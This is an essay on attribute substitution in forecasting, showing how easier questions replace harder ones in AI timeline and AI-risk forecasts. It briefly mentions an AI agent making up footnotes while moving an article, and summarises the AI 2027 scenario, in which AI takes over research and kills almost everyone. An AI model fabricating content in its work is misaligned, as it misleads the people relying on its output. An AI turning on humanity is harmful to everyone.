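# Attribute substitution in AI forecasting and how to avoid it

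## How an easier question takes the place of a harder one

Attribute substitution is the tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. Someone asked whether AI systems will run a mid-sized company's accounts unaided by the end of 2028 may picture the newest model, feel impressed, and say 80%. That person has answered the question "Is this model impressive?" without considering the accounting work or the deadline.

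Two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, put the idea forward as a common explanation for several mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had studied since the early 1970s. Forecasters mostly know it by another name. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in *Superforecasting*, their 2015 book about people with unusually good forecasting records, call it the "bait and switch". In either vocabulary there is a target question, which is the one somebody asked, and a substitute question, which is the one that gets the answer. (Kahneman and Frederick write "target attribute" and "heuristic attribute", because the people in their experiments were judging attributes of things, such as a size or a probability.)

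### From an impression to a percentage

Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), uses the question of what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year to show how an easier question replaces a harder one. Hardly anyone knows the answer, and finding out would take a survey. But people quickly sense how easily examples come to mind, such as a cousin or a colleague. Because that ease has some connection to the true proportion, it can pass for an answer.

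The person then converts the answer to the easier question into a number on the scale the harder one called for. Plenty of remembered examples might become "60%", and hardly any might become "20%". People make such conversions easily, even between scales that have nothing in common. Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein interpreted jurors' punitive awards as outrage converted into dollars. The conversion also hides the substitution, because an estimate of the break-up rate and a report on one's own memory would both be percentages.

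In the last step, a person checks the answer but fails to catch the problem. Kahneman calls fast, effortless thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. In his account, an impression arises through System 1, and people can use System 2 to question it but normally do so only lightly. If the impression seems plausible and close enough to the topic, they accept it.

Kahneman and Frederick compiled a partial list of things that people register without trying: size, distance, similarity, surprisingness, and whether something is good or bad. Probability isn't on the list, and neither is doubt, which Kahneman treats as a product of deliberate thought. A question about probability is therefore unusually easy to replace with another question, because people have ready impressions of related things but not of probability itself.

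The definition leaves out anchoring, where a number someone has just heard pulls their estimate towards it, because the person is still estimating the right quantity. A substitute can still be a good guide to the target question. Kahneman reports a study in which people judged the home team's chance of winning each of 20 basketball games and later rated the strength of the teams. The two sets of judgments correlated at 0.99, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Relative strength is a sensible basis for predicting a basketball game. Substitution causes errors when the target question includes something that the substitute leaves out.

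### Tom W.

The best evidence for this is an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973, almost thirty years before the theory took its present form. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003), a revised version of the lecture for economists, reports the design and the figures.

One group of participants estimated the percentage of graduate students in each of nine fields. Their average estimates ranged from 20% for humanities and education to 3% for library science. Two other groups read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who is intelligent but uncreative, likes order and neat systems, writes mechanically with occasional corny puns, and has little feel for other people. The similarity group ranked the nine fields by how much Tom W. resembles a typical student in each. The probability group, who were graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how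 likely Tom W. was to have specialized in each.

The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so similarity and field size were negatively correlated (−0.62). They also told the probability group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom W. was in high school, based on tests of dubious validity. A careful forecaster should rely on the sizes of the fields when the evidence is that poor.

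The probability group's average rankings correlated at 0.98 with the other group's similarity rankings. Their correlation with field size was −0.63, when it should have been positive. The group was asked how likely each field was, but in effect reported how well Tom W. fitted it.

Using separate groups makes this a real test of the hypothesis. If the same people had ranked the fields both ways, they might have copied one list from the other to look consistent, or noticed that the two questions differ and corrected themselves. If the probability group had thought about field sizes, its list would have looked quite unlike the similarity list, which would have counted against the hypothesis. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) describe a useful control in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. When people made the same sort of prediction about someone without a sketch, their rankings did follow the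 sizes of the fields, so they knew the relevant facts but stopped using them when given a sketch.

The 0.98 correlation is between group averages over nine fields. Averaging hides individual differences, so the correlation doesn't show that every participant substituted the easier question. Kahneman argues that most participants must have ranked the fields similarly, because otherwise the average rankings would not have been so widely spread out.

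### Happiness, dates and drowning birds

A second experiment changed what was on people's minds by varying the order of two survey questions. Fritz Strack and colleagues asked college students how happy they were with life in general and, immediately before or after, how many dates they had had in the past month. Kahneman reports that the answers correlated at only 0.12 when the happiness question came first, but at 0.66 when the dating question came first.

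The order of the questions could not have changed the students' lives. Kahneman's explanation is that the dating question brought up feelings about their love lives, which were still present when they answered the much harder question about life in general. A correlation of 0.66 doesn't prove that the students considered only dating, but it shows that the substitute need not be a permanent quirk of the mind and can be whatever a person was just thinking about.

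Substitution can also be detected without measuring the substitute. If people are answering a question that doesn't involve a quantity, changing that quantity in the target question should make little difference to their answers. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds, and varied the number of birds between groups. The estimated amount per household was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Kahneman interpreted this as people pricing their feeling about the image of one oil-soaked bird. This near-indifference to a quantity in the question is called scope insensitivity. In a forecast, the neglected quantity is often the time allowed for the event to happen.

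### Is the idea too vague to test?

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and long-standing critic of this research, thinks that labels such as "representativeness" (the technical name for the similarity that the Tom W. study measured) explain very little. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he compares them to inkblots into which a researcher can read anything. If people ignore the background frequency of something, the researcher says they judged by representativeness. If they give it too much weight, the researcher says they "anchored" on it and adjusted too little, so no result can count against the theory.

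Kahneman and Tversky had already replied to an earlier version of the charge. They argue that representativeness needs no prior definition because an experimenter can measure it, just as loudness researchers rely on listeners' reports. One group ranks by similarity, another ranks by probability, and the experimenter checks whether the rankings match. Gigerenzer had also objected that nobody told the Tom W. participants that the researchers had picked the sketch at random, and that without this information ignoring field sizes might be reasonable. Kahneman and Tversky point to a larger study in the same 1973 article, which mentioned random sampling in its instructions and had the same outcome.

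Gigerenzer argued that measuring a process is a fair way to start, but that someone eventually has to say what it is and when it will occur. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman later conceded that the original 1974 article never defined a heuristic, and he presented the 2002 account of attribute substitution as the missing definition. He also conceded that there is no finite list of possible substitutes and no general theory of what makes one thought come to mind sooner than another.

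Both sides seem right about different uses of the idea. The charge of vagueness fails when an experimenter names the substitute in advance and measures it separately, as with Tom W. But the charge is fair when someone explains a failed forecast by thinking up an easier question that would have produced the same number, since they can nearly always find one.

Gigerenzer also objects that some people may interpret the question differently from how the researchers meant it, and answer it on that basis. In another well-known problem, participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student with a record of activism. Of those who ranked outcomes by probability, 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That ranking can't be right if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But in ordinary English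 "probable" can also mean "plausible", and Gigerenzer cites studies in which some 20 to 50% of participants seem to have taken plain "bank teller" to imply that Linda was not a feminist. Kahneman accepts that such misunderstandings sometimes happen, but finds it hard to believe that educated people have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity. For forecasters, this means an odd answer can come from a loosely worded question as well as from attribute substitution.

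### Do people really not notice?

Kahneman writes that people who substitute an easier question "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one." Later work on a small arithmetic puzzle suggests that this claim is slightly too strong.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, because the bat then costs $1.05 and the two add up to $1.10, but most people first think of 10 cents. Frederick found that half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong.

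If the words "more than the ball" are removed from the bat-and-ball puzzle, the bat costs $1 and ten cents is the correct answer. This edited version is roughly the easier question that people substitute for the original, so researchers can use it to test whether people sense the difference. If people didn't notice the swap at all, those who answer "10 cents" should feel the same about both versions. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) reviews studies of this kind, in which people took longer over the original version or felt less sure of their answer to it.

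In Mata's first experiment, 59 students at Heidelberg solved three puzzles of the bat-and-ball type and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9. On average they got 1.86 right and believed they had got 2.41 right. Students who got some right and some wrong were more confident in their right answers, by about half a standard deviation. But their confidence in their wrong answers was still above the middle of the scale, and it matched the confidence students had in their correct answers to general-knowledge questions. The pattern was the same in a second study with 90 students.

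Another of Mata's comparisons shows that people get the usual puzzles wrong because of the tempting answer, not because the arithmetic is hard. About a hundred people recruited online tried three of these puzzles and three others that had messier numbers but no tempting wrong answer. One of the others asked the price of a piece of fruit if it and a cake cost $8.47 together and the cake costs $6.71. On average, people solved 2.44 of the three puzzles with messier numbers and 1.36 of the three usual ones.

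So "without noticing" is too strong if taken literally. People often have a faint sense that something is wrong, but they don't seem to know what it is, and they are still confident enough to give the answer. A forecaster would be unwise to rely on that faint sense, particularly because a forecast for 2030 can't be checked in ten seconds the way a puzzle can.

### The bait and switch

Tetlock came to the idea through forecasting tournaments. In 2011 he and Barbara Mellers started the Good Judgment Project, one of five research teams competing in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. Over four years, more than 20,000 volunteers made forecasts on nearly 500 questions about world affairs, most looking ahead between a month and a year. Tetlock and Gardner call the best 2% or so of these volunteers "superforecasters". The name can mislead because, as Slate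 Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out, two percent of forecasters will always be in the top two percent, and there is no evidence of a natural gap between them and everyone else.

When we face a hard question, we often "surreptitiously replace it with an easy one", usually unconsciously. *Philip Tetlock, Dan Gardner* (Principus, 2022), a page of excerpts from their book, includes this definition of bait and switch. Tetlock has also used the psychologists' term, attribute substitution, for example when warning forecasters in a class on Edge not to mistake an interesting story for an accurate forecast.

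In 2002 the US intelligence community stated that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and after the 2003 invasion it became clear that Iraq did not. It takes no effort to say whether the agencies' judgment was correct, but to say whether it was reasonable, one has to set aside the outcome and weigh the evidence as it stood in 2002, which even historians find hard. In a passage from the book that Econlib's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes at length, Tetlock and Gardner describe how people answer the easy question and sincerely believe they have answered the hard one. The same mistake can make a bad decision look good, as when a beginner at poker makes a foolish bet, gets lucky, and takes the win as proof of skill.

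The swap matters in the Iraq case because the two questions have different answers. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that the judgment was both reasonable and wrong. The analysts had made errors they could have corrected, but correcting them would mostly have made them less certain without changing their basic conclusion. Their estimate contained flat statements beginning "Baghdad has", when the evidence might have supported a probability of 60% or 70%. Tetlock and Gardner suggest that some members of Congress might not have backed the invasion if they had seen a number like that. A reader who concludes only that the analysts were wrong misses their misplaced certainty, which is the part another forecaster could learn from.

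The other case is a real forecasting question about Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader who died in 2004. In 2012, amid suspicions that he had been poisoned, French and Swiss investigators were to test his remains, and forecasters had to say whether either inquiry would find elevated levels of polonium, a radioactive poison. Anyone with views on the Middle East will first think of a different question, which is whether Israel poisoned him. They answer yes if they think Israel would do such a thing and no if they find the idea outrageous. In slides from a talk on the book's methods, Gardner labels the Arafat question "attribute substitution" and then breaks it into parts.

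Tetlock and Gardner use "unpacking" to mean listing what would have to be true for the answer to a question to be yes, and what would have to be true for it to be no. In Gardner's list for the Arafat question, scientists must first be able to detect polonium in a body eight years after death. This is far from obvious, because polonium-210, the isotope best known as a poison, has a half-life of about 138 days, so less than a millionth of it remains after eight years. If scientists can't detect the trace, the answer is no, regardless of what happened in 2004. Gardner then lists three ways the answer could be yes: Israel could have poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian rival could have poisoned him, or someone could have planted polonium for the investigators to find.

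An invented example shows how much the list can matter. One forecaster is 90% sure that Israel did it, and another puts the probability at 5%. If each answers the substitute question, their forecasts are 85 points apart. If they go through the list instead, the first gives a combined 4% to the other two routes, a rival or a planted sample, for a total of 94%. The second thinks those routes quite possible and gives them 30%, for a total of 35%. Both look into the chemistry and decide that the laboratories have an even chance of detecting polonium if it was ever there. If we ignore false alarms, their forecasts are then 47% and about 18%. They still disagree about Israel as much as before, but much of that disagreement doesn't affect the forecast.

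The list reveals the substitution because some of its items are irrelevant to the easier question. Someone can have an opinion on whether Israel killed Arafat without knowing about radioactive decay or considering planted evidence. A forecaster who writes those items down and sees that their first estimate ignored them can tell that they answered the easier question, even if nothing felt wrong at the time.

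## Judging how impressive a model is instead of what will happen by a date

A question about AI timelines usually names an event, a threshold and a date. In the earlier question, about whether AI will run a mid-sized company's accounts unaided by the end of 2028, the event is AI running the accounts. The words "mid-sized" and "unaided" set the threshold by ruling out a corner shop's books and a system that needs an accountant to correct it every week. Forecasters who judge how impressive the newest model is ignore all three parts. They can also overlook just one and still give a number that looks like a forecast.

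### The date

In early 2012 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, faced an armed uprising. Tetlock and Gardner describe how a forecaster might have judged whether his regime would fall. Soldiers were deserting and the fighting had reached the capital, but the regime had well-armed supporters and powerful allies in the region. If the arguments on each side felt about equally strong, the forecaster might have said 50%. That reasoning doesn't depend on the time allowed, so it would lead to the same answer whether the question covered the next day or the next two years.

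The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested whether forecasters really do this. One randomly selected group estimated the chance that the regime would fall within three months, and another group estimated it for six months. Regular forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. Nobody saw both versions, so the superforecasters can't have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The result surprised Kahneman, who had expected nearly everyone to be scope insensitive. (Assad stayed in power until December 2024.)

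A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two answers might be expected to lie. Suppose the hazard is constant, meaning that a regime that has survived so far always has the same chance of falling in the next three months. If P(t) is the probability that it falls within a time t, its chance of surviving that long is 1 − P(t). To last twice as long it has to survive two such periods in a row, so

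P(2t) = 1 − (1 − P(t))²

| | Three months | Six months | Six months, if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The superforecasters' 24% is a little below the 28% in the last column, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. A forecaster might have thought the regime was equally likely to be safe or to have a 30% chance of falling in each three-month period. That comes to 15% for three months and 25.5% for six. The six-month figure is below 28% because surviving the first three months is a sign that the regime is safe. The regular forecasters' answers are much harder to defend, because they imply that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would, if it survived, have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three.

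A constant hazard is a bad assumption for events that can only happen on a scheduled day, such as a court ruling or a product launch. It is also a bad one for many AI milestones, because the hazard rises as models improve. A forecaster who gives a milestone 15% in the coming year could reasonably give it well over the 28% that a constant hazard implies for the next two years. The formula is useful mainly as a prompt for the forecaster to explain why two forecasts depart from it.

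The Assad question was an unusually extreme case. On the other questions in these experiments, regular forecasters adjusted for the quantity in the question, but by less than they should have. Tetlock (2015) mentions in *Edge Master Class 2015* that they had similar trouble telling six months from twelve. Mellers and colleagues (2015) published the research in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* and concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) list scope sensitivity among the skills that superforecasters acquired, so other people may be able to learn it too. But the tournaments were about geopolitics, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that people neglect the date in the same way when the question is about AI.

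### The event

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage pushed back. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from the advice. The prediction was about how well AI would do the work, but the advice makes sense only if hospitals would also need far fewer radiologists.

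The ten years have now passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the decade. Their average salary rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

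Several things kept better scan-reading from reducing the number of radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it's unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that an AI system missed. Caseloads also rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. A forecaster who had broken the question into parts in 2016 could have listed most of these factors without knowing anything about neural networks.

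In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that his remark had been about image analysis only. That may well be what he meant, but advice about training radiologists depends on the whole job. It's hard to say whether he swapped one question for the other without noticing. He may instead have believed that radiologists do little besides read scans, which would be an ordinary factual mistake. The employment figures also don't show whether AI now reads scans better than radiologists do.

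A high score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems, can also lead people to infer that a model can do a whole job. *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published in February 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, discusses OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 realistic work tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, but the effects on the economy remained muted. The article attributes this to the fact that benchmark tasks have to be tidy and self-contained so that researchers can score them quickly, while much real work is neither.

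The article's author then gave AI agents three tasks from their own work. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but got many of the figures wrong. Another drafted a newsletter article, but even after about forty comments on the draft, the author preferred to start again from scratch. A third, asked to move a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack, made up the footnotes. For each task, the author estimated a 5% or 10% chance that AI would be able to do it by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by a date between late 2027 and early 2029.

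Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, but one of the author's points still applies. Even an AI system that could do all three tasks would not necessarily take the job, because the author would spend more time on the remaining tasks. If AI wrote better podcast questions, for example, the human would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Epoch AI therefore warns that people who reason that "job X is just doing Y", and then forecast when AI can do Y, will tend to expect automation too early. Forecasters can still use a benchmark openly as a proxy if they then ask what it leaves out.

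### The threshold

A forecaster can also keep the event and the date in mind but lose track of how much has to happen. In August 2026, on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra revisited ten forecasts from January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, Cotra had thought an easier task about 80% likely and a harder one about 20% likely. The harder task in mathematics was to write, from scratch, a paper that could get into a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

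By the summer, AI agents had answered more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed formal proof checkers, and Cotra decided that AI had clearly met the forecast. When Cotra said so on X, several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. Cotra had answered "Has AI proved something publishable?" instead of "Can AI write the paper?" Cotra now calls the result ambiguous, but thinks AI has met the forecast "in spirit", because Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when writing it. Part of the problem was that the forecast's wording required more than Cotra meant.

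Other forecasts on the list had thresholds that were just as easy to miss. One was a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters and a plot, made from a one-paragraph prompt. An AI model helping with the scoring at first counted this as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, it could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Another forecast required an AI agent to play the card game *Slay the Spire 2* about as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice, using only general-purpose software. By August, agents could play the game, but the forecast was still open. The best-known attempt used purpose-built software and still lost all 21 runs at a slightly raised difficulty.

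### What is hard for people

A model is impressive partly because it does things people find hard. A forecaster who doesn't know how hard a task is for AI usually has some idea how hard it would be for a person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people use a task's difficulty for humans to judge its difficulty for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person, and was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found harder.

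The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict, as accurately as they could, how ChatGPT would perform on particular problems, and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person would perform. Predictions for people fell steeply as the problems got harder for humans, with a slope of −0.65. Predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply, at −0.32, although ChatGPT's actual performance hardly changed. If participants had answered only "How hard is this for a person?", the two slopes should have been about the same. They seem to have relied partly on that question.

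Participants also learned how ChatGPT had done on another problem. Their expectations rose more after it succeeded on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after it failed on an easy problem than on a hard one. This would be sensible if ChatGPT were a student. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices.

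In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or to an AI system, and saw after each decision whether their pick had succeeded. There were two types of problem. The AI system solved 66% of each type, while humans solved 78% of one and 23% of the other, so the best policy was to give humans the first type and the AI system the second. When the AI system had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it appeared as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

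*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the same habit on a larger scale. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task and trained a program to predict people's revisions. They used its predictions to work out how well various models would do on the questions people would trust them to answer.

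GPT-4 scored best of eight models for a user who trusts a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right. For a user who demands 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. The differences are small and the users were simulated. A plausible explanation is that a stronger model gives people more reason to trust it, including on questions where it fails. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that answered an economics question correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong.

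ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but the abilities of AI models are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

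Consistency matters for any threshold like "unaided". Suppose a month's bookkeeping takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time. A demonstration of any one step would look excellent, but if the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them, the model will finish the month without an error only about 54% of the time.

### How much an impressive release should count

An impressive new model is still evidence about what will happen. Here is an invented example. A forecaster gives the question about company accounts a probability of 20%, and then a company releases a remarkable model. The forecaster thinks that a release this good had a probability of 0.9 if AI will be running such accounts by the end of 2028, and 0.6 if it won't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

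(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The forecast rises by only seven points because the release was fairly likely either way. To go from 20% to 80%, the forecaster would have to believe that the release was 16 times as likely if AI will be doing the accounts by 2028 as if it won't. Few product launches are such strong evidence about a deadline years away. Estimating the two probabilities also makes the forecaster consider the event, the threshold and the date again, because it requires imagining a world in which the answer is no.

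### When blunders make forecasts too low

The same swap makes a forecast too low when a model is unimpressive. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the mistakes as equally useless, but some were odder than others. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, and advice on baby food is a strange one. Of the participants who saw understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Yet the chatbot's answers were helpful about 95% of the time, according to a talk on the podcast Colloquy.

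A widely shared AI blunder could plausibly affect forecasts in the same way. People would then judge how embarrassing the mistake is instead of how quickly such mistakes are disappearing. This is a guess about forecasters, because the parents in the experiment were only choosing a link.

Recent forecasts have been too low more often than too high. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one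 of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, but the reasons Todd gives are mostly errors in extrapolating a trend rather than attribute substitution. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94% by September. Progress had sped up in 2024 and Todd didn't know whether that would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

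Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected problems with known answers to be much easier for AI than ones that need new ideas. Forecasters who want to avoid substitution should separate these two kinds of problem, as Todd did, but the forecast was still far too low.

Other scorings are less one-sided. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. An earlier analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of research publications. A general habit of being unimpressed by AI wouldn't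 explain errors in both directions. Showing that substitution is behind the slow forecasts would require measuring the substitute separately, as in the Tom W. study. Perhaps one group could rate how foolish a model's mistakes look while another predicts how soon it will stop making them.

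## Easier questions that replace questions about AI risk

A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score usually learns the result within a year or two. But if the question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a forecaster who says no must wait more than seventy years to find out, and if the answer is yes, nobody will be alive to check. Someone forecasting whether a coup will succeed can also look up how often past coups did, but human extinction has no past cases to count. Most people do have a strong feeling about AI, the companies that build it, or the people who warn against it. That feeling comes to mind immediately and can take the place of the harder work of estimating a probability.

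People may predict differently when they won't soon find out whether they were right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They suggest that people look harder for evidence on their own side when they don't expect a result to embarrass them soon. This would explain the pattern, but so would an honest belief that the danger will arrive late.

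### "Is this a good story?"

In the Edge class, Tetlock showed two questions about the next thirty years. One asked how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would kill at least 1,000 people. The other asked the same about a flood caused by an earthquake collapsing a dam. The first question already includes every flood in the second, so the second event can't be more probable. Tetlock said most people don't find this obvious. The earthquake and the dam make a better story, and people answer "Is this an interesting story?" instead of the question about probability.

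This is the rule that most participants broke in the Linda problem. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more likely, because the scenario's probability is multiplied by the detail's, which is never more than 1. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true. It may still feel more convincing than a vague prediction, because each step seems to explain the next. Judging how convincing a scenario feels instead of how likely it is therefore raises probability estimates for detailed scenarios.

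In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a much longer story of this kind. In it, AI agents take over coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence (abilities far beyond any human's) during 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone. A reader who finishes it thinking "that is probably how it will go" may be judging how smoothly the events follow each other rather than how likely they are.

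In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, value the scenario's detail because it can turn out to be wrong. They put a lot of effort into "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and grading these gives them another way to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. A scenario in which AI simply becomes powerful at some point would be more probable, but nobody could grade it. Tetlock complains that pundits use words like "could" and "possibly" so often that nobody can score their predictions.

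In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they had predicted for 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In a preliminary July update, the figure was about 75%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the predicted 85%. The February figure is an average over categories of prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that across individual predictions, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

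These percentages measure how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario's schedule. Someone who reads "65%" as the chance that the scenario comes true has again substituted an easier question, "Is the scenario on schedule?", for "How likely is the scenario?" The graded predictions covered quantities such as revenue, test scores and computing power, which could all match the scenario without AI ever turning against people.

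A sceptic can also misapply the conjunction rule. Extinction is at least as probable as any one scenario that ends in it, and may be much more probable if there are many such scenarios. Finding a weak step in *AI 2027* makes that story less probable, but it makes extinction less probable only to the extent that other routes need the same step. Tetlock warns against the opposite mistake of imagining several vivid futures and giving them such generous probabilities that the total exceeds 100%.

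### "Whom do I trust?"

Tetlock told the same class that "Does my side know the answer?" is a hard question, and that audiences replace it with the easier question of whether they trust their own side or the other side more to know. This substitution pulls a person's estimate towards whatever their own side believes, so it can bias the estimate up or down.

Some partisan forecasts are deliberate cheerleading rather than attribute substitution. Tetlock described a commentator who predicted a surge for Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election and later admitted that he had only wanted to cheer up his own side. But Tetlock thinks most pundits couldn't say how much of a prediction is about accuracy and how much is about loyalty. He suggests noticing whether your probabilities shift when you enter a tournament that will score them.

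In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, according to a post that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. The institute defines extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Someone who can't judge the arguments might side with the superforecasters because of their forecasting records, or with the experts because they know the field.

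By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both had expected too much of climate technology and too little of AI, but the superforecasters underestimated AI by more, as they also did in Todd's later scoring. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

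| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, and none were statistically significant. This is a loose test, because the 38 questions used to measure accuracy included matters such as the price of hydrogen. But it gives no support for concluding that the experts are also right about extinction, or for settling that question by picking the better forecasters.

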